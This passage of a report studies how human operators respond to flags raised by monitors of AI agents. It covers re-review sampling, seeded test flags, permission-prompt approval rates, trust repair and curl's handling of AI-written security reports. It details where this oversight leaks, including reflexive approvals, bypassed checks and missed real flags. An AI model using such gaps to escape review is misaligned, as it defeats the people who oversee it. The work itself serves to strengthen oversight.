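To learn how many dismissed flags were real, the company has to recheck some of them. It should choose them at random, hide the first operator's decision, and give them to someone with paid time to check each one fully. It should also mix in flags that operators acted on. Otherwise the reviewer will know that a colleague has already dismissed every flag in the pile, and will probably be inclined to agree.

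Suppose the company re-reviews 300 of 1,000 dismissed flags and finds no real ones. Each real flag had a 70% chance of being outside the sample, so if there were eight, the chance of missing them all would be:

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

If nine of the 1,000 flags were real, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.04. The company can therefore rule out nine or more real flags at 95% confidence, but not eight. Since the monitor raises about 18 real flags a week, operators could still be dismissing eight of them, or over 40%. The table shows what the company could rule out with other sample sizes if those samples also contained no real flags.

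| Dismissed flags re-reviewed, out of 1,000 | Hours | Real flags there could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 28 |
| 300 | 150 | 8 |
| 500 | 250 | 4 |
| 800 | 400 | 1 |

A sample of 100 is useless here, because it can't rule out that operators dismissed all 18.

If the 300 flags include three real ones, the best estimate is that the full 1,000 include ten. If operators also acted on eight real flags that week, they dismissed about 10 of the 18 real flags, or 56%. This estimate is very uncertain. Finding three is compatible with anywhere from 3 to 26 real flags among the 1,000, so the share dismissed could be between 27% and 76%. Several weeks of re-reviews would narrow this range.

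The company can save time by sampling unevenly. It might re-review every dismissed flag from the data detector and one in twenty from the command detector, then count each real flag found in the second group as twenty. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction warnings, instead focused on the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. It reviewed eight random overrides from each and found 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. This approach is good for finding problems, but it can't show how prescribers in general behave.

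#### How clinical studies judge overrides

Hospitals have the most experience of checking whether people are dismissing real warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

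The override rate is a poor measure of how often people dismiss real warnings. In one study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Even if every kidney alert that clinicians accepted was correct, they still dismissed about three-quarters of the correct kidney alerts.

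Studies that examine only overridden alerts can't give the exact share of real alerts dismissed, because they don't show how many of the accepted alerts were real. The Seoul researchers could calculate that share because they reviewed both groups.

The reviewers' judgements seem informative, since all five of the 23 studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more of it. But reviewers don't always agree with each other. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, agreement was excellent, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In Seoul, it was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

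Reviewer errors matter more when real flags are rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of harmless flags real. In a sample of 300 dismissed flags, about three harmless ones will be counted as real. If the sample came from 1,000 dismissed flags, the company will conclude that operators dismissed about ten real ones, when they may have dismissed none. A second person should check every dismissed flag that the reviewer calls real, if necessary by asking the user what they wanted the agent to do.

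#### Flags that software dismisses

At the largest AI companies, software makes most of the decisions to dismiss warnings. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that automated filters at Anthropic reduce roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts to the 50 or so cases a week that reach human reviewers. The filters may be right nearly every time, but if the company re-reviewed a random 300 of the dismissed transcripts and found nothing, there could still be about 1,000 real problems a week among the rest. To settle the question at that scale, the company would need to take far larger samples or concentrate on the most suspicious transcripts.

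A company can also start with problems it discovered by other means and check whether a monitor had flagged them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers keep records of defects in AI-generated work, including how serious each was, when someone found it and whether a person had reviewed the work. Developers using a monitor should also record whether it flagged the defect and who closed the flag. This method provides good examples of dismissed warnings but misses any whose damage nobody has noticed.

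### Seeded test flags

A seeded test flag is one with a known right answer that the company places among ordinary flags to see how operators respond. Seeding avoids the main difficulty with re-review, which is finding the flags that point to real problems. In one large security operation mentioned in the research survey on security alerts, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, so a random sample of 300 alerts would have about a 3% chance of including one of these. Seeding is also the only practical way to learn how staff would respond to a kind of flag that has never yet pointed to a real problem, such as OpenAI's severity 4.

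Suppose the example company has added the second check from the previous section, so that its operators get 67 flags a week, 17 of them real. It adds five test flags a week for twelve weeks, and operators act on 45 of the 60. The rate is 75%, and the 95% interval is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) = 0.75 ± 0.11

The true rate is therefore probably between 64 and 86%. If operators treat real flags the same way as tests, they dismiss between two and six of the 17 each week. Sixty tests are enough to judge a team but not each member of it. An operator who acts on seven out of ten tests could have a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 90%.

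These tests cover only what happens after a flag reaches the operator. To test the whole system, the company would have to plant a bad session for the monitor to find. If the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, a second check passes 95% of those real flags, and operators act on 75% of the real flags they receive, only about 64% of bad sessions would lead to action.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want AI companies to report the share of seeded flaws that reviewers miss, the time from flag to review, and the time from review to fix.

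#### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this gives screeners more threats to find, gives them feedback and measures their hit rate. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before they resume work.

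At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon was oddly placed or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they still caught about 82% of the others, so the unrealistic images may have raised the overall rate only modestly. The rate on real threats could be lower still, since real attackers try to hide things.

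Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores probably overestimate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on fake threats also do better on a certification test. They also found that only 8% of images looked unrealistic when the weapon was inside a bag, compared with 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. An AI company might get more convincing tests by adding a harmful step to a long, untidy session than by writing a short session from scratch.

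#### How seeding can go wrong

Five test flags a week, at half an hour each, take 2.5 hours that an overloaded operator would otherwise spend on real flags.

Careful operators may also discover that a test flag is false when they check it. For example, if the flag is for an agent sending out 41,000 customer records, an operator who looks in the company's logs will find no such transfer and correctly dismiss the flag. The company would then wrongly record that a careful operator missed a real problem. It can avoid this by planting matching log entries, staging the transfer with dummy data, or counting a proper check as a success whatever the operator decides. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was easier to run, because Anthropic only had to change the text of a command on the screen and record whether the tester approved it.

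The most serious danger is that operators learn to think of flags as drills. In the example, 5 of the 22 flags a week that deserve action are tests, which is probably tolerable. If the monitor raised only one real flag a week, five of every six convincing flags would be tests, and an operator who saw an alarming flag could reasonably assume it was a test. The proportion is even higher at airports, where nearly every gun on the screen is fake. An AI company should reveal a test only after the operator has responded, and require the same response to every flag, including stopping the agent. It also needs a quick way to cancel that response when a test has interrupted a customer's work.

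Seeding tests also changes the behaviour it measures. An operator who expects tests, and who will hear about any they miss, has more reason to read every flag. This helps while the tests continue, but the results don't show how operators behaved before the tests began or how they would behave if the tests stopped.

### Approval rates for AI agents

The published figures on how people respond to AI agents are mostly approval rates. Claude Code users, for example, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many click through by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9%. A user who approved 97% would reject thirty prompts in a thousand and could still approve the dangerous one.

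The 97% also leaves out every action for which users had already switched the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

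Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than necessarily trust in the agent.

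Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as those who didn't (61% against 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

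These are volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and the volunteers don't represent developers in general. The accounts also concern approval without close review, which is harmless if the action itself is harmless. No AI company seems to have published how often users override a monitor's pause, and that figure wouldn't show how often users dismiss real warnings either, unless the company also checked which pauses were justified.

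Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closer to an answer because the company knew that every swapped command was dangerous. With 1,053 tests, chance could move the 13.6% result by only about two percentage points. Few developers could work out their own rate from past approvals, since only 20% of those surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do.

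## Restoring attention to a source that has been repaired

A company that finds its operators dismissing real flags can fix the monitor, but the operators will still judge the new version by the old one's record. Under the beta model, the earlier operator who found 2 real flags in 40 estimates a precision of 3/42, or 7%. Suppose the company then installs a version that is right half the time. If the operator checks the next n flags and half are real, the estimate becomes:

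estimated precision = (3 + n/2) / (42 + n)

It takes about 48 checked flags to reach 30%. I think 30% is a reasonable target because people in Getty and colleagues' experiment switched from slow to immediate responses somewhere between 25% and 39%. If an operator opens only one flag in ten, the monitor has to raise about 480 flags to get there.

The old record should count for less if the monitor has demonstrably changed. An operator who gives that record a quarter of its original weight counts it as 0.5 real flags and 9.5 false ones, so the estimate starts at 1.5/12 and reaches 30% after only 11 checked flags. The table assumes 19 flags a week, the number the example company's monitor raises at its strictest threshold.

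| Weight of the old record | Flags the operator checks | Flags raised before the estimate reaches 30% | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 48 | 2.5 |
| Full | One in ten | 480 | 25 |
| A quarter | All | 11 | Less than 1 |
| A quarter | One in ten | 110 | 6 |
| Full | One in ten, counting the rest as false | Never | Never |

In the last row, the operator finds that half of the flags they open are real, but they open so few that only one flag in twenty seems real to them. Their estimate drifts down from 7% towards 5%, even though the monitor has become ten times as precise.

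These figures are for an operator with average luck. Among operators who give the old record a quarter of its weight, about 90% would have an estimate above 30% after 30 checks. A company that wants nearly every operator to notice the improvement should therefore plan for 30 checks per operator rather than 11.

The beta model also gives a flag from last year as much weight as one from this morning, whereas people tend to give recent results more weight. Under another common model, the delta rule, each result moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the flag was real and towards 0% if it was false. With a fraction of 5%, the average estimate would rise from 7% to 30% in about 15 checks. An operator who learned this way would also lose confidence faster after a run of false flags.

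### When failures count for more than successes

So far, a real flag and a false one have had equal weight. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, also use a beta distribution, but they give successes and failures separate weights, which they estimate for each person. If a system succeeds a share r of the time, trust eventually settles at:

trust = (r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

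If the weights are equal, trust settles at r. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. With those weights, trust in a monitor that is right half the time would settle at about 29%, however many flags the operator checked.

Guo and Yang tested their trust model on data from 39 people who had searched images from simulated drones for threats and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. Guo and Yang also identified three types of participant, which they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Members of the same team may therefore regain trust at very different rates.

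Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much people's trust in an automated aid changed from one trial to the next. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and found out whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

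| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

At these rates, trust would stay level only if the aid were right about three-quarters of the time. So operators might report less and less trust in a monitor that is right half the time, even if it used to be much worse. The changes in trust would probably get smaller as trust fell, though. The aids in both experiments were also right at least 70% of the time, so neither experiment shows how trust in a very poor source recovers.

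A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly. A company could therefore deliberately show operators real flags about problems they would have missed. A wrong recommendation lowered trust less when the person ignored it and got the right answer, which is another reason to make false flags quick and harmless to dismiss.

These models describe what people say about their trust. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people's estimates of an alarm's precision predicted their responses better than their trust did. So an operator who complains about the new monitor may still open its flags.

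### Telling people that the monitor is better than it is

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995), tried to get people to respond to alarms more often without making the alarms more accurate. They compared three groups of 20 students. Students responded more often when they were told that false alarms were rarer than they really were, and also when the alarms were made more urgent.

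The first method is deceptive, and people who check flags can discover the deception. Suppose a company says that half of its monitor's flags are real when only 5% are. About 60% of operators will find that the first ten flags they check are all false. If the company's claim were true, only one operator in a thousand would find this.

An operator who catches the company in this lie has good reason to ignore its next announcement. If the company later does fix the monitor, this operator may give the old record full weight and need 48 checked flags to be convinced, while a colleague who believed the announcement would need 11. The company could therefore lose more attention through the lie than it gained.

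A manager might still argue that the lie is harmless or even beneficial. In the earlier example, flags with a precision of 1.8% are worth checking for the company but not for the operator, whose minimum is 2.5%. Telling operators that the precision is 5% would get them to check these flags.

However, the operators would spend time on those checks only because they didn't know the truth. The company can get the same checks honestly by paying for the time. If an inflated figure leads operators to believe wrongly that most flags are real, they may also start stopping legitimate work without checking the flags first. Many students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments acted on alarms without checking them when they knew that most were right.

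A company can mislead operators even with true figures, such as precision measured on a balanced test set. Operators need to know what share of the flags in their own queue have proved real. Sometimes telling them this is enough to raise response rates, because an operator who gave up after an unlucky start may underestimate the monitor.

Making every flag more urgent suggests more danger than the evidence supports, even though it doesn't involve a false statistic. It also doesn't help operators tell real flags from false ones, so they will presumably respond to more of both. The emergency departments in Johansson and colleagues' study responded much faster to high-severity alarms, and they would probably lose that advantage if they gave every alarm the same label.

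### Apologies and denials

A company that has been honest about its monitor still has to decide what to say about the old false flags. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apologies and denials by people. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant and to watch a filmed job interview. In the film, the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, the rumour was that she did it on purpose or that she didn't know the tax rules. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

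An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, and a denial worked better when the accusation was about integrity. Kim and colleagues think this is because people treat one success as good evidence of competence and one dishonest act as good evidence of dishonesty. An accountant can admit incompetence and promise to learn, but admitting to cheating gives people strong evidence that he is dishonest.

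In a second experiment with 444 students, an official investigation then found the applicant guilty or innocent. The same pattern held, but trust was lower when the investigation contradicted what the applicant had said, even when the applicant had apologised and turned out to be innocent. Neither response seems to have fully repaired trust, because ratings were generally lower than those a separate group gave before hearing the rumour.

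False flags are normally failures of competence, so these results favour admitting them. The results also suggest that overstating a monitor's precision is especially risky, because it turns a problem of competence into one of integrity. But the students were judging a stranger from a single interview, and they only rated her.

The result about apologies and innocence matters for product design. Suppose a monitor's software displays an apology for the interruption whenever a user dismisses a flag. If the flag was correct, the apology wrongly implies that it was a mistake. The software should display an apology only after someone confirms that the flag was false.

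Designers often choose a low threshold and accept the false alarms that follow, so not every false alarm comes from incompetence. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) describes an experiment in which a human or robot partner led the participant into a hazard. People's views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when it explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but only their view of its ability recovered when it explained that it had knowingly taken a faster, riskier route. A company that chose a low threshold should still say so, but it may have to show that the choice benefits the operators as well as itself.

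The best response may also depend on whether researchers measure opinions or behaviour. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes an experiment in which a robot broke the trust of 82 people and then either apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot had presented the failure as a matter of integrity and then denied it, although Kim and colleagues' students gave that combination the more favourable ratings.

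### Robots that keep making mistakes

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). After three mistakes, none of the four responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Esterwood concluded that a robot should try to win back someone's trust only once it has definitely mastered the task.

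Robert describes the result as "three strikes and you're out", which seems too pessimistic for a repaired monitor. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that Esterwood and Robert's robot kept failing, so trust may have had too little time to recover between mistakes. Their experiment is better evidence about what happens when a company keeps apologising for a monitor it hasn't repaired.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it said nothing about the first failure. A company that promises no more false flags from a repaired monitor will almost certainly break its word, because even if half of the monitor's flags are real, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the next three is false. The company can instead promise a rate, such as about half the flags being real, and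 publish the results.

#### How much words help

Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total. Each experiment compared a robot's attempt to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Individual results also vary a lot. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites an earlier review by the same two researchers that found no consistent effects.

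Some newer experiments are more encouraging. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. One piece of inaccurate advice sharply reduced their trust. An explanation afterwards restored it, and there was some evidence that trust ended up higher than before the error. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

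Han and Ko see this as a chance to strengthen trust through good explanations. It is also a reason for caution, because an explanation doesn't by itself improve the next piece of advice. People who trust an adviser more after it has made a mistake and explained it well may be responding to the quality of the explanation. The experiment measured trust, satisfaction and intention to rely on the advice, so it doesn't show whether people would later have followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

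An apology can also improve people's feelings about a source more than their confidence in its work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated a robot before and after a scripted failure, and again after it apologised. Their ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but those of its competence only partly. The paper recommends that robots giving information should offer evidence people can check, such as a photo of the workspace. For a monitor, that would mean showing the log entries behind a flag.

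Action may restore trust better than words. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, had people work online with a robot that repeatedly let them down and then sent a message. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. A company might compensate operators by counting the hours they spent on false flags as overtime. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites research in which people trusted a robot more if it tried to fix its own mistake, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing.

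Research on trust in general provides the strongest argument for fixing the monitor first. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 69 studies with 7,769 people, which found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of how much people trusted it. The same may be true of warnings, since the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, at first rejected AI-written security reports but later came to accept them.

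### Trust without better responses

Nearly all these experiments measured what people said about a source. A company needs operators to act on real flags and dismiss false ones, and they can get worse at this even as they rate the source more trustworthy. The formula for a monitor's sensitivity also works for operators, if the hit rate is the share of real flags they act on and the false alarm rate is the share of false flags they act on. The figures in the table are invented.

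| | Real flags acted on | False flags acted on | Operators' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |
| After a persuasive apology, with the same monitor | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |
| After a real repair, with evidence in each flag | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

A survey would probably show more trust after both changes. After the apology, however, operators catch more real problems only because they are more willing to accept any warning. They also stop seven times as many harmless agents and have become worse at telling the two apart. Some companies might accept the extra stops if the problems are serious enough, but they could get the same result more easily by pausing agents automatically.

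Restoring trust in an unimproved monitor also uses up goodwill. Operators who return to it will see another long run of false flags after being told it had improved. The first to give it another chance will probably be the most conscientious operators, and they will also be the first to find out that nothing has changed.

### A sequence for recovery

#### Fix the monitor and check the repair

The company should test the new version before saying anything to operators. It can run the monitor silently for a week or two and have a reviewer check the flags. If 10 of the first 20 are real, the true precision is probably between about 27% and 73%, so the improvement over 5% is not luck. If five or fewer are real, a claim that half the flags are real is very probably wrong, because a monitor with 50% precision would do that badly only about 2% of the time.

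If a monitor is judged by precision alone, it can look repaired when it is only raising fewer alerts. At its strictest threshold, the example company's old monitor has a precision of nearly 50% but misses more than half of the bad sessions. Operators who regained confidence in it might also start to assume that sessions without alerts are fine. The company should therefore run the new version on past sessions that contained confirmed problems and tell operators how many it caught.

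#### Show the new record

Operators can justify giving the old record less weight only if they know what has changed. The company should tell them that 2 of 40 flags from the old version were correct, that it has added a second check with access to server ownership records, and that 10 of the new version's first 20 flags were correct. It should also tell them how many known problems the new version missed. Putting a version number on each flag would help operators keep the two records apart, but giving an unchanged monitor a new name would deceive them again.

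The announcement will be more convincing if someone other than the monitor's developers has checked the figures. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* lists third-party certification among the safeguards that reduce people's sense of risk. A check by an experienced operator might be just as convincing, since teammates know how sceptical that operator was before.

#### Require checks for a limited period

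Even a good announcement won't reach an operator who closes flags without reading them. The company should require each operator to check about 30 flags from the new version and record whether each was real, and it should give them paid time to do this. At half an hour per flag, this takes 15 hours per person. An operator who receives all 19 flags a week would finish in about a week and a half.

A larger team could share the work of checking flags. If six operators checked five each, the company could show everyone the combined record of 30 results. Operators may give a colleague's result less weight than their own, so each should still see some real flags firsthand. The company should also keep showing the false ones, because leaving them out would make the source look more accurate than operators would find it the next week.

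The period of required checking needs an end date and a condition for stopping early. If the results fall well below what the company announced, the company should tell operators, withdraw the claim and resume fixing the monitor, because forcing people to keep checking a bad source would only give them more evidence against it.

#### Measure after the requirement ends

While operators are required to check every flag, their checking doesn't show that their attention has recovered. The company should compare how they respond to test flags planted before the repair and after the requirement ends. About 22 test flags in each period would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 80% in the share of real flags that operators act on. The company should also track how many false flags they act on, and repeat the test a few months later, when the announcement is no longer fresh.

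If operators' responses haven't improved, the company can ask them how many of the last twenty flags were real. If they say two when the answer is ten, they are still relying on the old record and need to see more results. If they say ten but still leave flags unopened, they already know the monitor has improved, so the company should look at how long a check takes and what work they have to put aside for it.

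## How curl's maintainers rejected and then accepted AI-written security reports

Curl, a free program for transferring data, is installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, servers and other devices. Anyone can report a possible security flaw to its maintainers, and in recent years many people have used AI to find the flaws or write the reports. The maintainers spent much of 2025 trying to keep out bad AI-written reports. By the spring of 2026, almost every report involved AI, and the maintainers were confirming as large a share of reports as they had before the bad AI-written ones became a problem.

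Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has recorded the change in blog posts and weekly emails. Although the warnings came from many strangers using different AI tools rather than from one monitor, the maintainers' job was much like an operator's, since they had to check whether each warning was real.

### One genuine report in twenty

In January 2024, Stenberg wrote about a reporter who had admitted using Bard, an early Google chatbot. Muffett's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* quotes Stenberg's remark that the admission made it easier to "close the report and move on". Hasnain (2024), under the same title, quotes another passage, in which Stenberg expected AI to become useful for finding flaws but had seen no good examples yet.

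Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 that about one report in six had described a real security flaw before the flood of AI reports, and that the figure was now one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) put the figure at about 5% for the first half of 2025. About 20% of reports in that period were "slop", Stenberg's word for junk that people generate with AI and send without checking.

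The slop that the team recognised can't explain the whole decline in the share of genuine reports. Even if none of it was genuine, only about 6% of the remaining reports were, far below the earlier one in six. Either people were also writing more bad reports themselves, or AI had written more of them than the team recognised, and Stenberg suspected some of both.

Three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Even at the low end, the team spent about 30 hours per real flaw, compared with about nine when one report in six was real. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

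Evidence makes a warning quicker to check only if the reader can confirm the evidence independently. One report from May 2025, for example, described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included output from a debugging tool. The supposedly vulnerable function didn't exist and the output was fake, but Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time on the report.

### Declarations, bans, ridicule and the end of payment

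In May 2025, the maintainers began requiring everyone who reported a flaw through HackerOne, their reporting platform, to say whether they had used AI. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), they said they would ask follow-up questions of anyone who said yes and instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg added that the team had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

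The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they used AI. An honest answer brought them only extra questions and suspicion. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but this doesn't deter someone with a new account.

The maintainers also tried public shaming. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their warning to people who waste their time: "we will ban you and ridicule you in public." Stenberg thought this helped somewhat, but not enough.

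Since 2019, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, with rewards ranging from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg believed the top reward led people to label every flaw they reported as critical, which made the label useless. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. In etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* (2026), he said the aim was to "brake the flood in order not to drown".

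### The AI findings that maintainers welcomed in 2025

The team never rejected everything that came from AI. On August 11, 2025, three months after the announcement about bans, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real flaw in curl that it had found with an AI agent. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) calls this the first report that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately.

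In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in an old login feature and then sent a list of over 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, which also has an AI analyser, reported a real vulnerability and sent more lists. By mid-October the team had worked through 809 findings from the two tools and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 17, 2025.

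Stenberg praised the tools even though about 85% of these findings led to no fix. One reason is that many of the unfixed findings were correct but too minor to act on, and few were obviously wrong. Another is that the findings were quick to check. Stenberg and a colleague did most of the work on Rogers's first list within a couple of days. If each worked two ten-hour days, they spent about 12 minutes per finding, compared with at least 90 minutes of the team's time for an ordinary report.

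It also helped that the maintainers knew who had sent the findings and could talk to the senders. People often generalise one algorithm's failure to others, but Stenberg wrote that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI". He could see this because the good and bad reports came from identifiable senders in the same months.

The contrast was sharpest in December 2025. In an email on December 13, Stenberg reported that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. In another on December 20, he counted twelve new submissions on HackerOne, none of them confirmed, alongside a stream of good reports, some sent by email. Someone who judged all AI reports by a single track record would have badly underrated the good ones.

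The maintainers kept reading what arrived on HackerOne too, unlike the operator who closes flags unread and so never finds out that a monitor has improved. They were angry with the source and tried to shut much of it out, but they still got feedback on almost everything they received.

### What changed in March 2026

The team moved its reporting to GitHub when it ended the bounty, but GitHub lacked features it needed, so the team returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports changed from that day, and that almost all were now made with AI. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, and many more of the rest than before pointed to a real bug, even if it wasn't a security problem.

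In May 2025, the team knew of no real report that had used AI, so an admission of AI use was almost enough to reject a report. By April 2026, nearly all reports, real or not, used AI, so the same admission no longer helped the team judge them. The signs that Stenberg had used to spot AI, such as perfect English, excessive politeness and great length, presumably lost much of their value too. If the team had kept rejecting reports with these signs, it would have thrown out most of its real warnings.

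Stenberg remained sceptical of AI companies' claims. In May, the team received a scan of curl by Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access because of its hacking ability. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, the team accepted only one, of low severity. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that one of the others was an ordinary bug and three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. These errors concerned code that existed, unlike the invented function of the year before.

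Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", but also said he hoped for more scans with it and other AI tools. He had good reason, because the same scan reported about twenty ordinary bugs with very few false positives. A maintainer who gets that many useful fixes from a source can tolerate a few overstated vulnerabilities.

Later that year, the team received a report of a far more serious flaw. They rated it high severity, only the third flaw in curl to get that rating since 2021, and brought their next release forward to October 14 because of it. Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), lists it as one of 22 vulnerabilities that the release fixes, but Stenberg doesn't say in his announcement who found it or whether they used AI.

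### Overload after the distrust had gone

Better reports still meant more work for the maintainers. In an email on April 18, 2026, Stenberg called the good reports "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is", and wrote that a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average. In the first half of 2025, the team got about two a week (see the table).

| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
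| Reports a week | 2 | 8.4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15.5% |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed a week | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Other reports a week | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Precision had tripled, but the team was getting almost four times as many reports that weren't vulnerabilities. The real ones took even more work, because each needed a patch, a search for when the flaw first appeared and a public advisory. On one Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's email of May 18, 2026. Later that month, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours.

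curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that the team would read about any emergency in August. This is alert fatigue without much source discounting, and more accurate reports couldn't fix it.

The pause seems to have done what the maintainers wanted. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had feared an avalanche of reports when it reopened, but it received only seven in the first week and confirmed one of them (Stenberg's emails, August 2026). The following week, it received a slop report and banned the sender, but didn't turn against other reporters. Still, the team had to pause its assessments again days before the September release (Stenberg's email, September 5, 2026).

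A company can't copy this with a monitor, because its agents would keep working while nobody read the flags. It would have to pause the agents too, add reviewers, or raise the threshold. Curl's experience also suggests that higher precision may not end the problem, because if a better monitor finds many more real faults, someone has to fix them.

### Why the reports improved

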